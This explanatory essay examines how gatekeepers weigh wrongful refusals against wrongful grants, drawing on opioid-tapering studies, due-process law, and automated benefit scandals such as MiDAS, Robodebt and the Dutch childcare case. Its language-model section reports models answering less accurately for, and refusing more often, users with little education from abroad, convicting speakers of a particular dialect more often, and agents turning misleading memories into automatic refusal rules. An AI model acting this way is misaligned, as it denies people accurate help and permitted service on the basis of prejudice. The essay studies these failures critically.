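For painkillers, the best evidence on B comes from Americans on long-term opioids whose doctors reduced their doses. UC Davis Health's *Is reducing opioids for pain patients linked to higher rates of overdose* (2021) describes a study of 113,618 patients on stable, fairly high doses. Emergency visits and hospital admissions for overdose, intoxication or withdrawal were 68 percent more frequent after a reduction than without one, and mental health crises were twice as frequent. Psychiatric News (2021) puts the absolute difference at roughly three to four events per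 100 patients a year.

Doctors may have cut the doses of patients who were already in trouble, which would make dose reduction look more harmful than it is. *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022) partly addresses this by comparing 19,377 patients with themselves before the reduction. In the second year after it began, overdoses and withdrawals rose from 3.5 to 5.4 per 100 patients a year, and mental health crises rose from 3.0 to 4.4. The researchers had expected fewer emergencies once patients had adjusted. Patients who had stopped opioids completely by then had no clear increase in overdoses. The increase was largest among those whose doses were back near the old level or had fallen by less than half, so an unstable supply may be more dangerous than a low one. The CDC's 2022 guideline also cites a study that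 linked varying doses to overdose.

*Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change* (Larochelle, Lodi and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to measuring the harm to honest patients, because it excluded people with signs of misuse, such as repeated early refills. Among 199,836 patients, 0.96 percent of those on a stable dose had an overdose or a suicidal crisis within about ten months, compared with 1.10 percent after a gradual reduction and 1.28 percent after an abrupt stop. The difference between an abrupt stop and a stable dose could be due to chance.

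If a gatekeeper wrongly reduced the doses of 1,000 honest patients, these figures imply one or two extra emergencies, while the first study's figures imply 30 or 40 over a year. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the first study also counted alcohol intoxication and emergency visits for anxiety. Neither count covers all of B, because both leave out ordinary pain, which is most of the harm to such a patient.

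Some opioid dose reductions go well. Zhou, Pak and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, followed 12,866 people who had recently begun long-term high doses at Kaiser Permanente, a health system with a programme for reducing opioids safely. Patients whose doses started to fall within three months had about half the overdose risk of the others over the next year, although the study recorded overdoses in only 75 people. Among older Americans on Medicare, Yang, Prajapati and colleagues (2025), in *Opioid Tapering and Opioid Overdose, Opioid Use Disorder, and Mortality*, found fewer overdoses but more deaths from all causes after rapid reductions. Patients whose doses went up had more overdoses and more deaths.

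The patient six weeks out from surgery has taken opioids for much less time than most of these people. *Associations between stopping prescriptions for opioids, length of opioid treatment, and overdose*, an NHS summary of a study of 1,394,102 US veterans, covers shorter treatments. People who stopped after up to 30 days of opioids had 1.67 times the risk of death from overdose or suicide of people who continued. The risk was 2.8 times as high after 31 to 90 days, and 6.77 times as high after more than 400 days. People who stop may differ from people who continue, so stopping may not have caused all of the increase.

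He is also asking for extra pills, which an agent can refuse without ending his current prescription. If it doubts him, it can keep his dose steady until a doctor examines him. This avoids stopping the drug abruptly, which revised US drug labels warn against for physically dependent patients, according to OR Manager (2025).

A refusal hurts an applicant more if he can't go elsewhere. In Lagisetty, Healy and colleagues' *Access to Primary Care Clinics for Patients With Chronic Pain Receiving Opioids*, researchers phoned 194 clinics in Michigan, posing as the son or daughter of a woman who took opioids for pain. Seventy-nine clinics (41 percent) said they would not prescribe them to her.

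### What happens when a liar gets the pills

Much of the harm from a false grant falls on people who never spoke to the gatekeeper. Powell, Pacula and Taylor (2020), in *How Increasing Medical Access to Opioids Contributes to the Opioid Epidemic*, studied the start of Medicare's drug coverage in 2006, which increased the opioid supply most in states with many older residents. They estimated that a 10 percent increase in medical supply raised opioid deaths by 7.1 percent. Deaths also rose among people too young for the new coverage, who presumably took pills prescribed to somebody else. The 7.1 percent estimate is an average over all prescriptions, and a pill probably does more harm if the person who gets it plans to sell it.

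Opioids can hurt honest patients too, so B should be the medicine's benefit minus its risks. Epocrates' *FDA tightens opioid labeling to spotlight long-term risks* (2025) reports that, in the studies behind the new labels, 22 percent of long-term patients misused their opioids and 1 to 6 percent became addicted. The National Academies' *Veterans, Prescription Opioids and Benzodiazepines, and Mortality, 2007–2019* (2025) found a higher risk of suicide among veterans newly given opioids than among those newly given other painkillers. If more opioids would do the patient more harm than good, B is negative, and the agent should refuse them even if it is certain he is honest.

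The formula also assumes that refusing a liar does no harm, which is wrong if he is addicted. *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose* (Kennedy, Crabtree and colleagues, 2022) followed 14,037 people in British Columbia who took opioids for pain. Among people with no diagnosed addiction, those who stopped had 1.44 times the overdose risk of those who continued. Among people with a diagnosed addiction who were not receiving a treatment drug such as methadone, those who stopped had 3.18 times the risk.

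Let R be the harm from refusing a liar. The expected harm from refusing is then (1 − q)B + qR, and the threshold for granting becomes B / (B + H − R), as long as H is greater than R. With B at 10, H at 40 and R at 15, the threshold rises from 20 to 29 percent. But the agent has options besides granting and refusing. In the same untreated group, patients had about a third of the overdose risk while their doses were falling gradually. An agent that suspects addiction should therefore refer the patient to a doctor who can treat it.

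### Loans that help and loans that hurt

In lending, both kinds of mistake cost money, among other things, but the lender and the borrower lose different amounts. Suppose the market trader asks for $2,000. If she is honest, the lender earns $150 from the loan and she makes $300 from the extra stock. If she has overstated her income, the lender loses $1,000 on average, counting liars who repay, and she loses $500 through fees and lost stock. A lender that counts only its own money should refuse her if the chance that she is lying is above 150/1,150, or 13 percent. If it counts her money too, the threshold is 450/1,950, or 23 percent.

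Those amounts are invented, and the evidence on whether loans help borrowers is mixed. In *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010), a South African lender reconsidered a random selection of applicants it had narrowly rejected. Six to twelve months later, the selected applicants were more likely to have kept their jobs and less likely to have gone hungry, even though the lender charged about 200 percent interest a year. The lender seems to have made a profit on these loans. By contrast, *The Real Costs of Credit Access* (Melzer, 2011) found that access to payday loans made it harder for American families to pay their rent, mortgages and utility bills.

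Neither study is about people who lied. A borrower who doubles her income on the form to get a larger loan is more likely than most to end up with payments she can't afford, so the harm to her belongs in H. Some people would leave that harm out because she brought it on herself. Leaving it out is easier to accept for an adult who understood the loan than for her children, or for a borrower whose broker wrote in the figure.

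A lender also sees every default, but it doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The most direct way to find out is to approve a few of them at random, as the South African lender did.

### Benefits paid and benefits stopped

If the claimant hides a partner and is overpaid $200 a month, taxpayers lose $1,200 before a six-month review. She gains the same $1,200, so society as a whole loses less than taxpayers do, unless the money would otherwise have gone to someone in greater need. The larger loss may come later, if other people hear that the lie worked and copy it.

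An agency that wrongly denies an honest claimant $200 takes it from someone with very little else. Repaying her in full six months later does not undo an eviction. Stopping benefits may also save less than it appears to. *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?* (Deshpande and Mueller-Smith, 2022) studied young people who lost disability benefits at 18 because Congress had tightened the review at that age. Losing the benefit increased the number of criminal charges against them by 20 percent over the next two decades, and the increase was concentrated in crimes that bring in money. The costs of enforcement and prison cancelled nearly all of the savings.

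That study measures the effect of losing a benefit, whether or not the review was correct. Food benefits are smaller than disability benefits, and most claimants are older than 18, so the effect of stopping food benefits could be much weaker. But the study is still a reason not to count the money an agency saves by refusing people as a net gain for the public.

### Who pays for which mistake

The person who decides rarely suffers from both wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals. When a doctor wrongly refuses painkillers, the patient suffers the pain, but a doctor who wrongly prescribes them may have to answer to a licensing board. A lender loses money it has lent when a borrower defaults, but only the profit it would have made when it refuses a good borrower. An operator that feels one loss more than the other will set its threshold in the wrong place, even if its calculations are correct.

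The next table returns to the first example, with q at 5 percent, B at 10, H at 40 and a check at 1.

| Losses the operator counts | Grant | Refuse | Check | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of both | 2 | 9.5 | 1 | Checks |
| A tenth of B, all of H | 2 | 0.95 | 1 | Refuses everyone |
| All of B, a tenth of H | 0.2 | 9.5 | 1 | Grants everything |

The operator in the second row saves 0.05 per applicant by refusing everyone instead of checking, and its applicants bear most of a loss of 9.5. The operator in the third row resembles the brokers who arranged stated-income mortgages.

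SNAP creates a similar imbalance for states. The federal government can penalise a state for paying people on its rolls too much or too little, but not for wrongful denials, which it tracks separately. Under a 2025 federal law, states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more must pay part of the benefits themselves from fiscal 2028. A state could lower its error rate by demanding more proof from everyone, and honest claimants who gave up would not count against it.

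Michigan's unemployment agency had an even more direct incentive, because fraud penalties went into its own contingent fund. From 2013 to 2015, it let software called MiDAS find people guilty of fraud, often with no employee involved. Those people had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of the automated findings and concluded that 93 percent were wrong.

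An operator is unlikely to correct for losses that it neither bears nor sees. A regulator can make the operator compensate people it wrongly refuses, or can set the threshold itself. Compensation works only if someone finds the wrongful refusals, so the operator also has to let outsiders review a random sample of all its refusals.

### *Mathews v. Eldridge* and the automated refusal

American constitutional law has its own version of this weighing. In 1972 a state agency asked George Eldridge, who received federal disability benefits, about his health. It obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, told him it thought he was no longer disabled, and gave him a chance to reply in writing. He disagreed, but his benefits stopped. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before that happened, as the Supreme Court had required for welfare payments in *Goldberg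 v. Kelly* (1970).

The Court ruled against him. Writing for the majority in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, Powell (1976) listed three things to weigh. The first is the private interest at stake, which corresponds roughly to B. The second is the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk. The third is the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard (which corresponds to c) and the money paid to ineligible people in the meantime (which is part of H).

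Powell reasoned that disability benefits don't depend on financial need, so a worker who loses them may have other income. Disability decisions also rest mainly on medical reports, which doctors can put in writing, whereas welfare cases often depend on whether a witness is truthful. He also warned that the cost of protecting undeserving recipients might "come out of the pockets of the deserving."

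In Mathews v. Eldridge, the majority accepted that a worker whose disability benefits were wrongly stopped might wait more than a year for a final decision. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, the lender foreclosed on his home, creditors took the furniture, and he, his wife and their children slept in one bed. Brennan thought the majority's estimate of the loss to a typical disabled worker was speculation.

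#### If an agent stops the claimant's benefit

Due process binds governments, so a private lender or pharmacy doesn't have to follow *Mathews*, but a state would have to if its AI agent cut off the claimant's food benefit because it concluded that she lived with a partner. Federal rules already give her a right to a hearing, so the constitutional question is mainly what the state must do before it stops the benefit.

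Her interest is close to the one in *Goldberg*, because she needs the benefit to eat. The risk of error is also high, since the dispute is about who lives in her home and whether she is telling the truth. The Court in *Goldberg* thought written submissions were inadequate for such disputes, partly because many recipients couldn't write well and couldn't adapt their arguments to what the official cared about. An AI agent could fix some of this by speaking her language, asking follow-up questions and telling her exactly which evidence counts against her.

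A hearing is useful more because a recipient can answer the evidence than because an official can judge her honesty in person. People are barely better than chance at spotting lies, so watching her speak adds little. But if the agent relied on a man's registration at her address, she could show that he moved out in March. The agent should therefore tell her what it found and give her time to reply before the payment stops.

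Software also changes the third factor. Powell worried about the cost of extra hearings, but an agent can send a notice, summarise the evidence and take a reply for almost nothing, so the state can't plausibly cite expense as a reason to skip those steps. It still costs money to hold a hearing before a human and to keep paying the claimant until then.

Two other parts of Powell's opinion fit automated decisions less well. He wrote that procedures should suit typical cases, not rare exceptions. One caseworker's mistake may be a rare exception, but software can repeat the same mistake in every similar file. He also gave weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who designed the procedure, which is a weaker reason for deference if they don't know how the software reaches its conclusions.

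In Michigan, the agency sent questions to online accounts that many former claimants no longer checked, then treated their silence as grounds for finding fraud. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court allowed some of these claimants to pursue due process claims against agency officials.

*Adaptable Due Process*, an article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, argues that the required procedures should change as benefit programmes do. In 1996 Congress gave agencies strong incentives to reduce the number of people on welfare, but agencies still use many of the safeguards they adopted after *Goldberg* and *Mathews*. If an agency now has more reason to refuse people, the risk of wrongful refusals is probably higher than when courts first approved those safeguards.

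### Wrongs that may have no price

Some critics reject this kind of weighing altogether. Mashaw (1976), in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus*, objected that the three factors in *Mathews* neglect values such as dignity and equality. An agency that tells an honest claimant she is lying about her home wrongs her, even if it apologises and pays her the next day. A larger B doesn't seem to capture that wrong, because the accusation would still be false however much money was saved elsewhere.

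A gatekeeper that won't say how bad each mistake is, however, still has to choose whom to refuse. If wrongly refusing an honest person were infinitely bad, it could never refuse anyone who might be honest, including people who would sell fatal drugs. Even the jurist William Blackstone used a finite ratio when he said it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In the formula, that ratio means convicting only when the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 percent.

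Ronald Dworkin took a position between these two in *Principle, Policy, Procedure* (1981). He argued that convicting an innocent person does a moral harm beyond the suffering it causes. In his view, people have a right to procedures that give this harm proper weight, and the same weight in every case, but not to the most accurate trial money can buy.

A gatekeeper can follow this by treating a refusal and an accusation as separate decisions. A lender can tell the trader that her bank deposits don't support the loan without suggesting that she invented the rest of her income. An agency can tell the claimant that it needs more evidence about who lives with her. A finding of fraud brings a penalty and a lasting record, so it should require much stronger evidence about her in particular, and a person should make that finding. The gatekeeper can then use the formula to help choose among the remaining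 options.

This reduces the insult but doesn't remove it, because a claimant who knows she told the truth will understand that the agency wants more evidence because it doubts her. Routine checks are easier to accept. If every patient who still reports severe pain six weeks after surgery gets an appointment with the surgeon, the appointment doesn't imply that any of them is lying.

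## Who gets wrongly suspected

Few gatekeepers can check everyone, and when they choose whom to doubt, some honest people are suspected far more often than others. A seasonal worker may look dishonest because her pay doesn't fit the software's assumptions, and an immigrant may look dishonest because past investigators distrusted immigrants. Benefit agencies in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands made such mistakes on a very large scale, each in a different way.

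### Michigan: silence as proof of fraud

MiDAS, the Michigan unemployment software described earlier, could label claimants dishonest without assessing whether they were lying. According to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, it compared employers' wage reports with claimants' statements and sent a questionnaire if the two didn't match. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper. If they missed the deadline, the system recorded that they had deliberately misled the state. Some multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even if the claimant also said she had not meant to give false information.

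Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The following May, after a former employer said she had quit, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account. She didn't answer, and a year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. Deleting them was careless, but it isn't evidence that she lied in 2013.

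The 93 percent error rate mentioned earlier comes from a partial review reported by the Associated Press (2017). *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) describes the full review, which covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Software alone had made 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85 percent of those. The agency had referred the other 22,589 to an investigator, and it reversed 44 percent of them. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

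Adding a human helped less than one might hope because staff used the same decision trees as the software, so an investigator who followed the rules would also treat silence as fraud. Most of the people cleared in the review had received money they weren't entitled to, but the agency had wrongly found that they intended to cheat.

Some people accused of unemployment insurance fraud had not been overpaid. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers a batch of 6,872 reversed fraud findings. In 72 percent of them, the agency had averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter, which could make the worker appear to have earned money in weeks without a job.

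In September 2015, the US Labor Department told Michigan that it had to investigate fully and let people answer the allegations before finding that they had committed fraud, and that an automated system could not make that finding. The director of Michigan's unemployment agency disputed this, according to a later opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, although the agency had by then switched off the automatic findings. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

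### Australia: a year's pay spread evenly

The main fault in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began looking for overpaid benefits in 2015, was averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps. Software took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the agency inferred that she had under-reported her income and asked her to prove otherwise. If she couldn't, it demanded money back.

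Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work and claims benefits for the other 13, reporting no income. The software averages her earnings over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 each, and treats her as having hidden that amount in every fortnight she claimed, even though her reports and the tax record are both accurate. An analysis in Austaxpolicy, based on a report for the official inquiry, found that averaging was especially unlikely to suit students because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

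The scheme also reversed the usual burden of proof by making recipients disprove the debts the agency claimed, sometimes with payslips from as far back as 2010. People who had changed jobs often would have had the most payslips to find, and income averaging was also most likely to get their earnings wrong.

The government admitted in court that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated in this way. It had asserted at least A$1.763 billion of these debts against about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government later agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval, according to Rowland's *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. The Federal Court's June 2026 judgment on approving a new settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026),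 called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration".

Some of the officials involved were dishonest while recipients were having to prove their honesty. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for ministers, and that another had misled the ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. It cleared four other people. The inquiry's evidence suggested that there was very little welfare fraud, according to a summary released by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry.

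### The Netherlands: nationality in a risk score

The Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, used a model to score applications for possible cheating, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a risk indicator, and called this discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held records of dual nationality for about 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted years earlier.

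A Dutch citizen and a Polish citizen with identical childcare bills could therefore receive different scores. Citizenship didn't affect how much childcare a family had used, and it affected eligibility only through residence status, which the authority could check directly.

The score caused only part of the harm. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), a parliamentary committee said the authority had investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency. The authority also refused payment plans to parents it labelled as deliberate cheats, and it often reclaimed a full year's benefit over a missing document or signature, or a small unpaid contribution. Even a perfectly fair risk score would not have prevented those reclaims. The committee blamed lawmakers and judges as well as officials.

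The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Better lie detection would not have fixed MiDAS or Robodebt, because both systems produced wrong results before anyone had considered whether the claimant was honest. If an agency replaced their fixed rules with a capable AI agent, the same mistakes could recur if the agent were told to treat a failure to reply as proof of guilt or to work out fortnightly wages from annual pay.

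### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam tried to learn from such failures. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations and used 15 pieces of information, such as a person's assets and previous benefit claims. It did not use gender, nationality or age. If the model flagged an application, investigators could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home, but a flag didn't mean refusal.

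Amsterdam measured bias in its welfare fraud model by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because the city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares this measure with several others for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
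|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch citizens by the first three measures and against Dutch citizens by the last. More careful programming can't generally remove this conflict. Let b be the share of a group that needs investigating, s the share of those people the model flags, and w the share of its flags that are wrong. The share of honest people it flags is then

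f = s × b/(1 − b) × w/(1 − w).

Suppose the model catches 75 percent of cases in both groups, and half its flags in each group are wrong. If 5 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other need investigating, the model flags about 4 percent of the honest members in the first group and about 8 percent in the second. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this relationship to show that an imperfect test can't equalise all its error rates between groups whose base rates differ.

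The base rate may be biased. The city had relied partly on its staff's judgments to label people as needing investigation, so if caseworkers had wrongly labelled more immigrants, the figures would show a difference that didn't exist. The label could cover honest mistakes on a form as well as lies.

#### What reweighting changed

In the first tests on recent applications, the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality at almost twice the rate of people with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training data, giving past cases that had needed investigation more weight if the person had a Western nationality and less if they had a non-Western one. It did the reverse for cases that had not needed investigation. This weakened the link the model learned between non-Western nationality and needing investigation.

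Reweighting nearly removed the gap that Amsterdam was trying to close. The city wrote in a public register that the model treated most groups more equally than the existing process did. But Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting had widened another gap, making full-time parents who had done nothing wrong even more likely than other people to be flagged.

The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in 2023. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, without being any better at finding applications that needed investigation. One likely reason is that more than half of the training cases had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people.

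The new bias might partly have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of people overall, a 22 percent difference would mean it wrongly flagged about 16.5 percent of women and 13.5 percent of men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. But the pilot also couldn't show that the model was fair, which the city needed to know.

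In November 2023 the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found such bias very hard to justify. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Some staff had wanted another year of testing.

After the city stopped the model, caseworkers again made the decision, and the city's analysis had found them more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The Pulitzer Center reports that Amsterdam had repeatedly delayed a promised study of human bias in its welfare process. A council of benefit recipients and advocates had objected to the project from the start, partly because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied.

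### Pain and race

In medicine, a person is usually the first to suspect a patient of lying. Treatment for pain in the United States has differed greatly by race. *Trends in Opioid Prescribing by Race/Ethnicity* (Pletcher et al., 2008) found that 31 percent of white patients received an opioid in emergency visits for pain from 1993 to 2005, compared with 23 percent of Black patients. *Racial Inequality in Prescription Opioid Receipt* (Morden et al., 2021) compared disabled Medicare patients within the same health systems. Black and white patients were about equally likely to receive opioids, but Black patients' average annual dose was 36 percent lower.

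The differences also arise where doctors don't have to rely on the patient's word. Todd and colleagues (2000), in *Ethnicity and Analgesic Practice*, studied 217 patients with broken arms or legs at an Atlanta emergency department. Staff gave pain medicine to 74 percent of the white patients and 57 percent of the Black patients, although their notes recorded similar complaints of pain. An X-ray can confirm a fracture, so better proof of injury would not have closed that gap.

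Unlike records, an experiment can rule out other differences between patients. For *The Influence of Patient Race and Activation on Pain Management in Advanced Lung Cancer*, Shields, Griggs and colleagues (2019) sent Black and white actors to 96 doctors in three states. The doctors had agreed to such visits but didn't know when they would happen. Each actor played a 62-year-old man with advanced lung cancer and poorly controlled pain. Some asked questions and made requests, while others were more passive.

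Across 181 visits, neither the patient's race nor their assertiveness significantly affected the opioid dose or whether treatment followed guidelines, although doctors assessed assertive patients' pain more thoroughly. When the researchers later analysed the two kinds of doctor separately, oncologists' odds of prescribing opioids to Black patients were 0.24 times their odds for white patients (range 0.07 to 0.81). Primary care doctors showed no such difference. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is a reason to run another experiment rather than firm evidence of bias.

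Other experiments have also found no effect. Tamayo-Sarver and colleagues (2003) sent written cases to American emergency doctors, and 2,872 replied. The patient's race did not affect whether they would prescribe opioids for a fracture, back pain or a migraine. Adding details that suggested a respectable life, such as a steady job, raised prescribing for back pain by 6 percentage points and for migraine by 4. In the video experiments on sciatica and arthritis described earlier, prescribing did not depend on who the patient was.

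*Racial Bias in Pain Assessment and Treatment Recommendations* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) found that about half of 222 white medical students and residents accepted at least one false belief about biology, such as that Black people have thicker skin. Those who held more of these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and recommended less accurate treatment. Those who held few of them did not rate the Black patient's pain lower.

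Experiments provide less evidence that doctors generally disbelieve Black patients than the gaps in treatment would suggest. They may miss some disbelief because doctors who agree to take part may be less biased than others, and because few people suspect a man with lung cancer of faking pain. The gaps may also come from which hospital patients use or what earlier doctors wrote in their files. An AI agent would be affected by those earlier notes too if it read the file before speaking to the patient.

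### How language models treat different applicants

A language model can infer an applicant's education or background from the way he writes, even if the form never asks about them. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested whether such information changes a model's answers. They put a short biography before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, and varied the person's education, English proficiency and country.

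All three models did worse on the misconception questions when the user had little education. The largest drop was on science questions. Claude 3 Opus got 95.6 percent right without a user biography, 91.7 percent when the biography described an American with little education, and 69.3 percent when it described an otherwise similar Iranian. GPT-4's accuracy did not change significantly in that comparison.

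Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer 10.9 percent of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.6 percent when given no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not refuse those users more often. All three models date from 2024, and the biographies stated each trait much more bluntly than most people would. The results show that such unequal treatment is possible, but they are weak evidence of how common it is in current models.

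Poor answers from an agent can also lead to wrongful suspicion. If an agent explains the household rule less accurately to a claimant with weak English, she is more likely to fill in the form wrongly, and a second agent may then flag her mistake as a lie.

In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing credibility. They asked older models to decide a hypothetical criminal case in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written, in either African American English or standard American English. The models convicted 68.7 percent of the African American English speakers and 62.1 percent of the others. Nothing in the text was about the crime, so a careful judge would not have convicted either group.

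Young and colleagues (2025) found no such bias when they asked GPT-4 and Google's Gemini for advice on painkillers. They made 480 versions of 40 real patient cases, changing only the stated race and sex, and neither affected the recommendations. But the test used explicit labels such as "Black", which developers train models to handle carefully. A gatekeeper should also test whether dialect or spelling changes its decisions.

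#### Suspicion that accumulates in memory

An agent that starts out fair may learn to distrust a group of people if it keeps notes between cases. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with memories that mixed sound information with misleading claims. One of the 36 mistakes it tested for was overgeneralising about bad customers. In the paper's example, a user passes on a forum's claim that anyone who returns more than 15 percent of purchases and wants a refund without sending the item back is after free goods. The agent turns this into a rule that automatically refuses such customers.

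The published rates combine all 36 mistakes, so they don't show how often models made this one. Over three rounds of questions, GPT-5's rate of unsafe answers rose from 49 to 78 percent when simulated users praised risky shortcuts and criticised caution. Without that feedback, the rate was 59 percent in the last round. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers in 55 to 67 percent of cases with the misleading memories, and in 21 to 32 percent without any memory.

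Letting the model look up facts and correct its own notes helped more than putting warnings in the instructions. This reduced Gemini's rate to between 13 and 19 percent without the biased feedback, and to 30 percent in the last round with the biased feedback.

A gatekeeping agent's mistaken rule could be especially hard to correct, because applicants refused under it never get a chance to prove it wrong. If managers praise the agent for low payouts, their feedback will also reinforce the rule. An operator can prevent much of this by stopping the agent from saving rules about groups of applicants to its memory, and by having a person approve any new reason for refusal.

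### Disbelief caused by prejudice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker defined testimonial injustice as prejudice causing a listener to give a speaker less credibility than he deserves. Her main example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, whom a white jury disbelieves although the evidence supports him. In her view, the jury wrongs him not only by convicting him but also by failing to treat him as someone who can know and tell the truth.

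Fricker doesn't count every mistaken doubt as an injustice. A listener who disbelieves an honest man because of good but misleading evidence makes an innocent error. Robodebt's false inference about a student's income would probably be such an error at first, because it came from arithmetic and not from a view about students. It stopped being innocent once officials knew that averaging was unreliable and kept using it, though not necessarily out of prejudice against students.

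The case is harder when the generalisation is true. Suppose 8 percent of applicants from one district lie about their household, compared with 4 percent from another. An agent that doubts the first group more is using accurate figures, so on Fricker's account it may not be prejudiced. But 92 percent of the people it doubts for that reason are honest, and they cannot control what the other 8 percent do. Relying on the district may also lead the agency to look for lies mainly where it already expects them, and the recorded difference will then grow.

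Whether software can be prejudiced is also debatable. Fricker describes prejudice as a judgment that resists evidence because of a bad motive or attachment, and a model may have neither. But the model's training text contains people's prejudices, and an applicant who is disbelieved because of her dialect loses just as much as if a prejudiced person had judged her. The operator is responsible if it could have tested for this bias and didn't.

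The wording of records can also lead an agent to doubt an applicant. *Testimonial Injustice* (Beach et al., 2021) analysed 9,251 medical notes about 3,374 patients. Notes about Black patients had 1.48 times the odds of putting the patient's words in quotation marks, which can suggest doubt, and used more phrases such as "claims" or "reports". In *Do Words Matter?* (Goddu et al., 2018), medical students and residents read one of two notes about the same man with sickle cell disease, which causes severe pain. Those who read the note with disparaging language chose less aggressive pain treatment. A gatekeeper could therefore give its agent the test results and prescriptions without the earlier writers' comments on whether the patient seemed honest.

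### When everyone must show the same papers

A gatekeeper might try to avoid prejudice by asking everyone for the same proof. If a lender counts only income that appears in bank records, it doesn't have to judge whether a trader sounds truthful, and her accent can't count against her.

Honest applicants don't all have the same documents. In a 2023 US survey by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, 1.9 percent of white households, 10.6 percent of Black households and 9.5 percent of Hispanic households had no bank account. If those rates held among honest borrowers who qualified, a rule requiring bank records would exclude 19 of every 1,000 white borrowers and 106 of every 1,000 Black borrowers. People who apply for loans are probably more likely to have accounts, so the real numbers would be lower, but the ratio between the groups could still be large.

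By Fricker's definition, this lender doesn't commit testimonial injustice, because it gives no weight to anyone's word. It may still treat people unfairly. In the United States, a lending rule that excludes far more people of one race has long been open to legal challenge, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Those challenges have become harder as federal agencies have stopped supporting them.

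Prejudice can also enter earlier, when someone decides which facts need proof. Suppose a government accepts a homeowner's word on a tax deduction but demands a lease, two bills and a landlord's letter from a benefit claimant who says she lives alone. Every claimant faces the same demand, but officials may have chosen it because they distrust claimants. A useful test is whether officials ask for similar proof from richer people who have as much to gain from lying.

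Requiring the same proof from every applicant protects them from an individual gatekeeper's prejudice, but not from unequal access to records or prejudice in the rule itself. A gatekeeper can do better by requiring equally strong evidence from everyone but accepting different forms of it, such as supplier invoices from a trader who has no bank account.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

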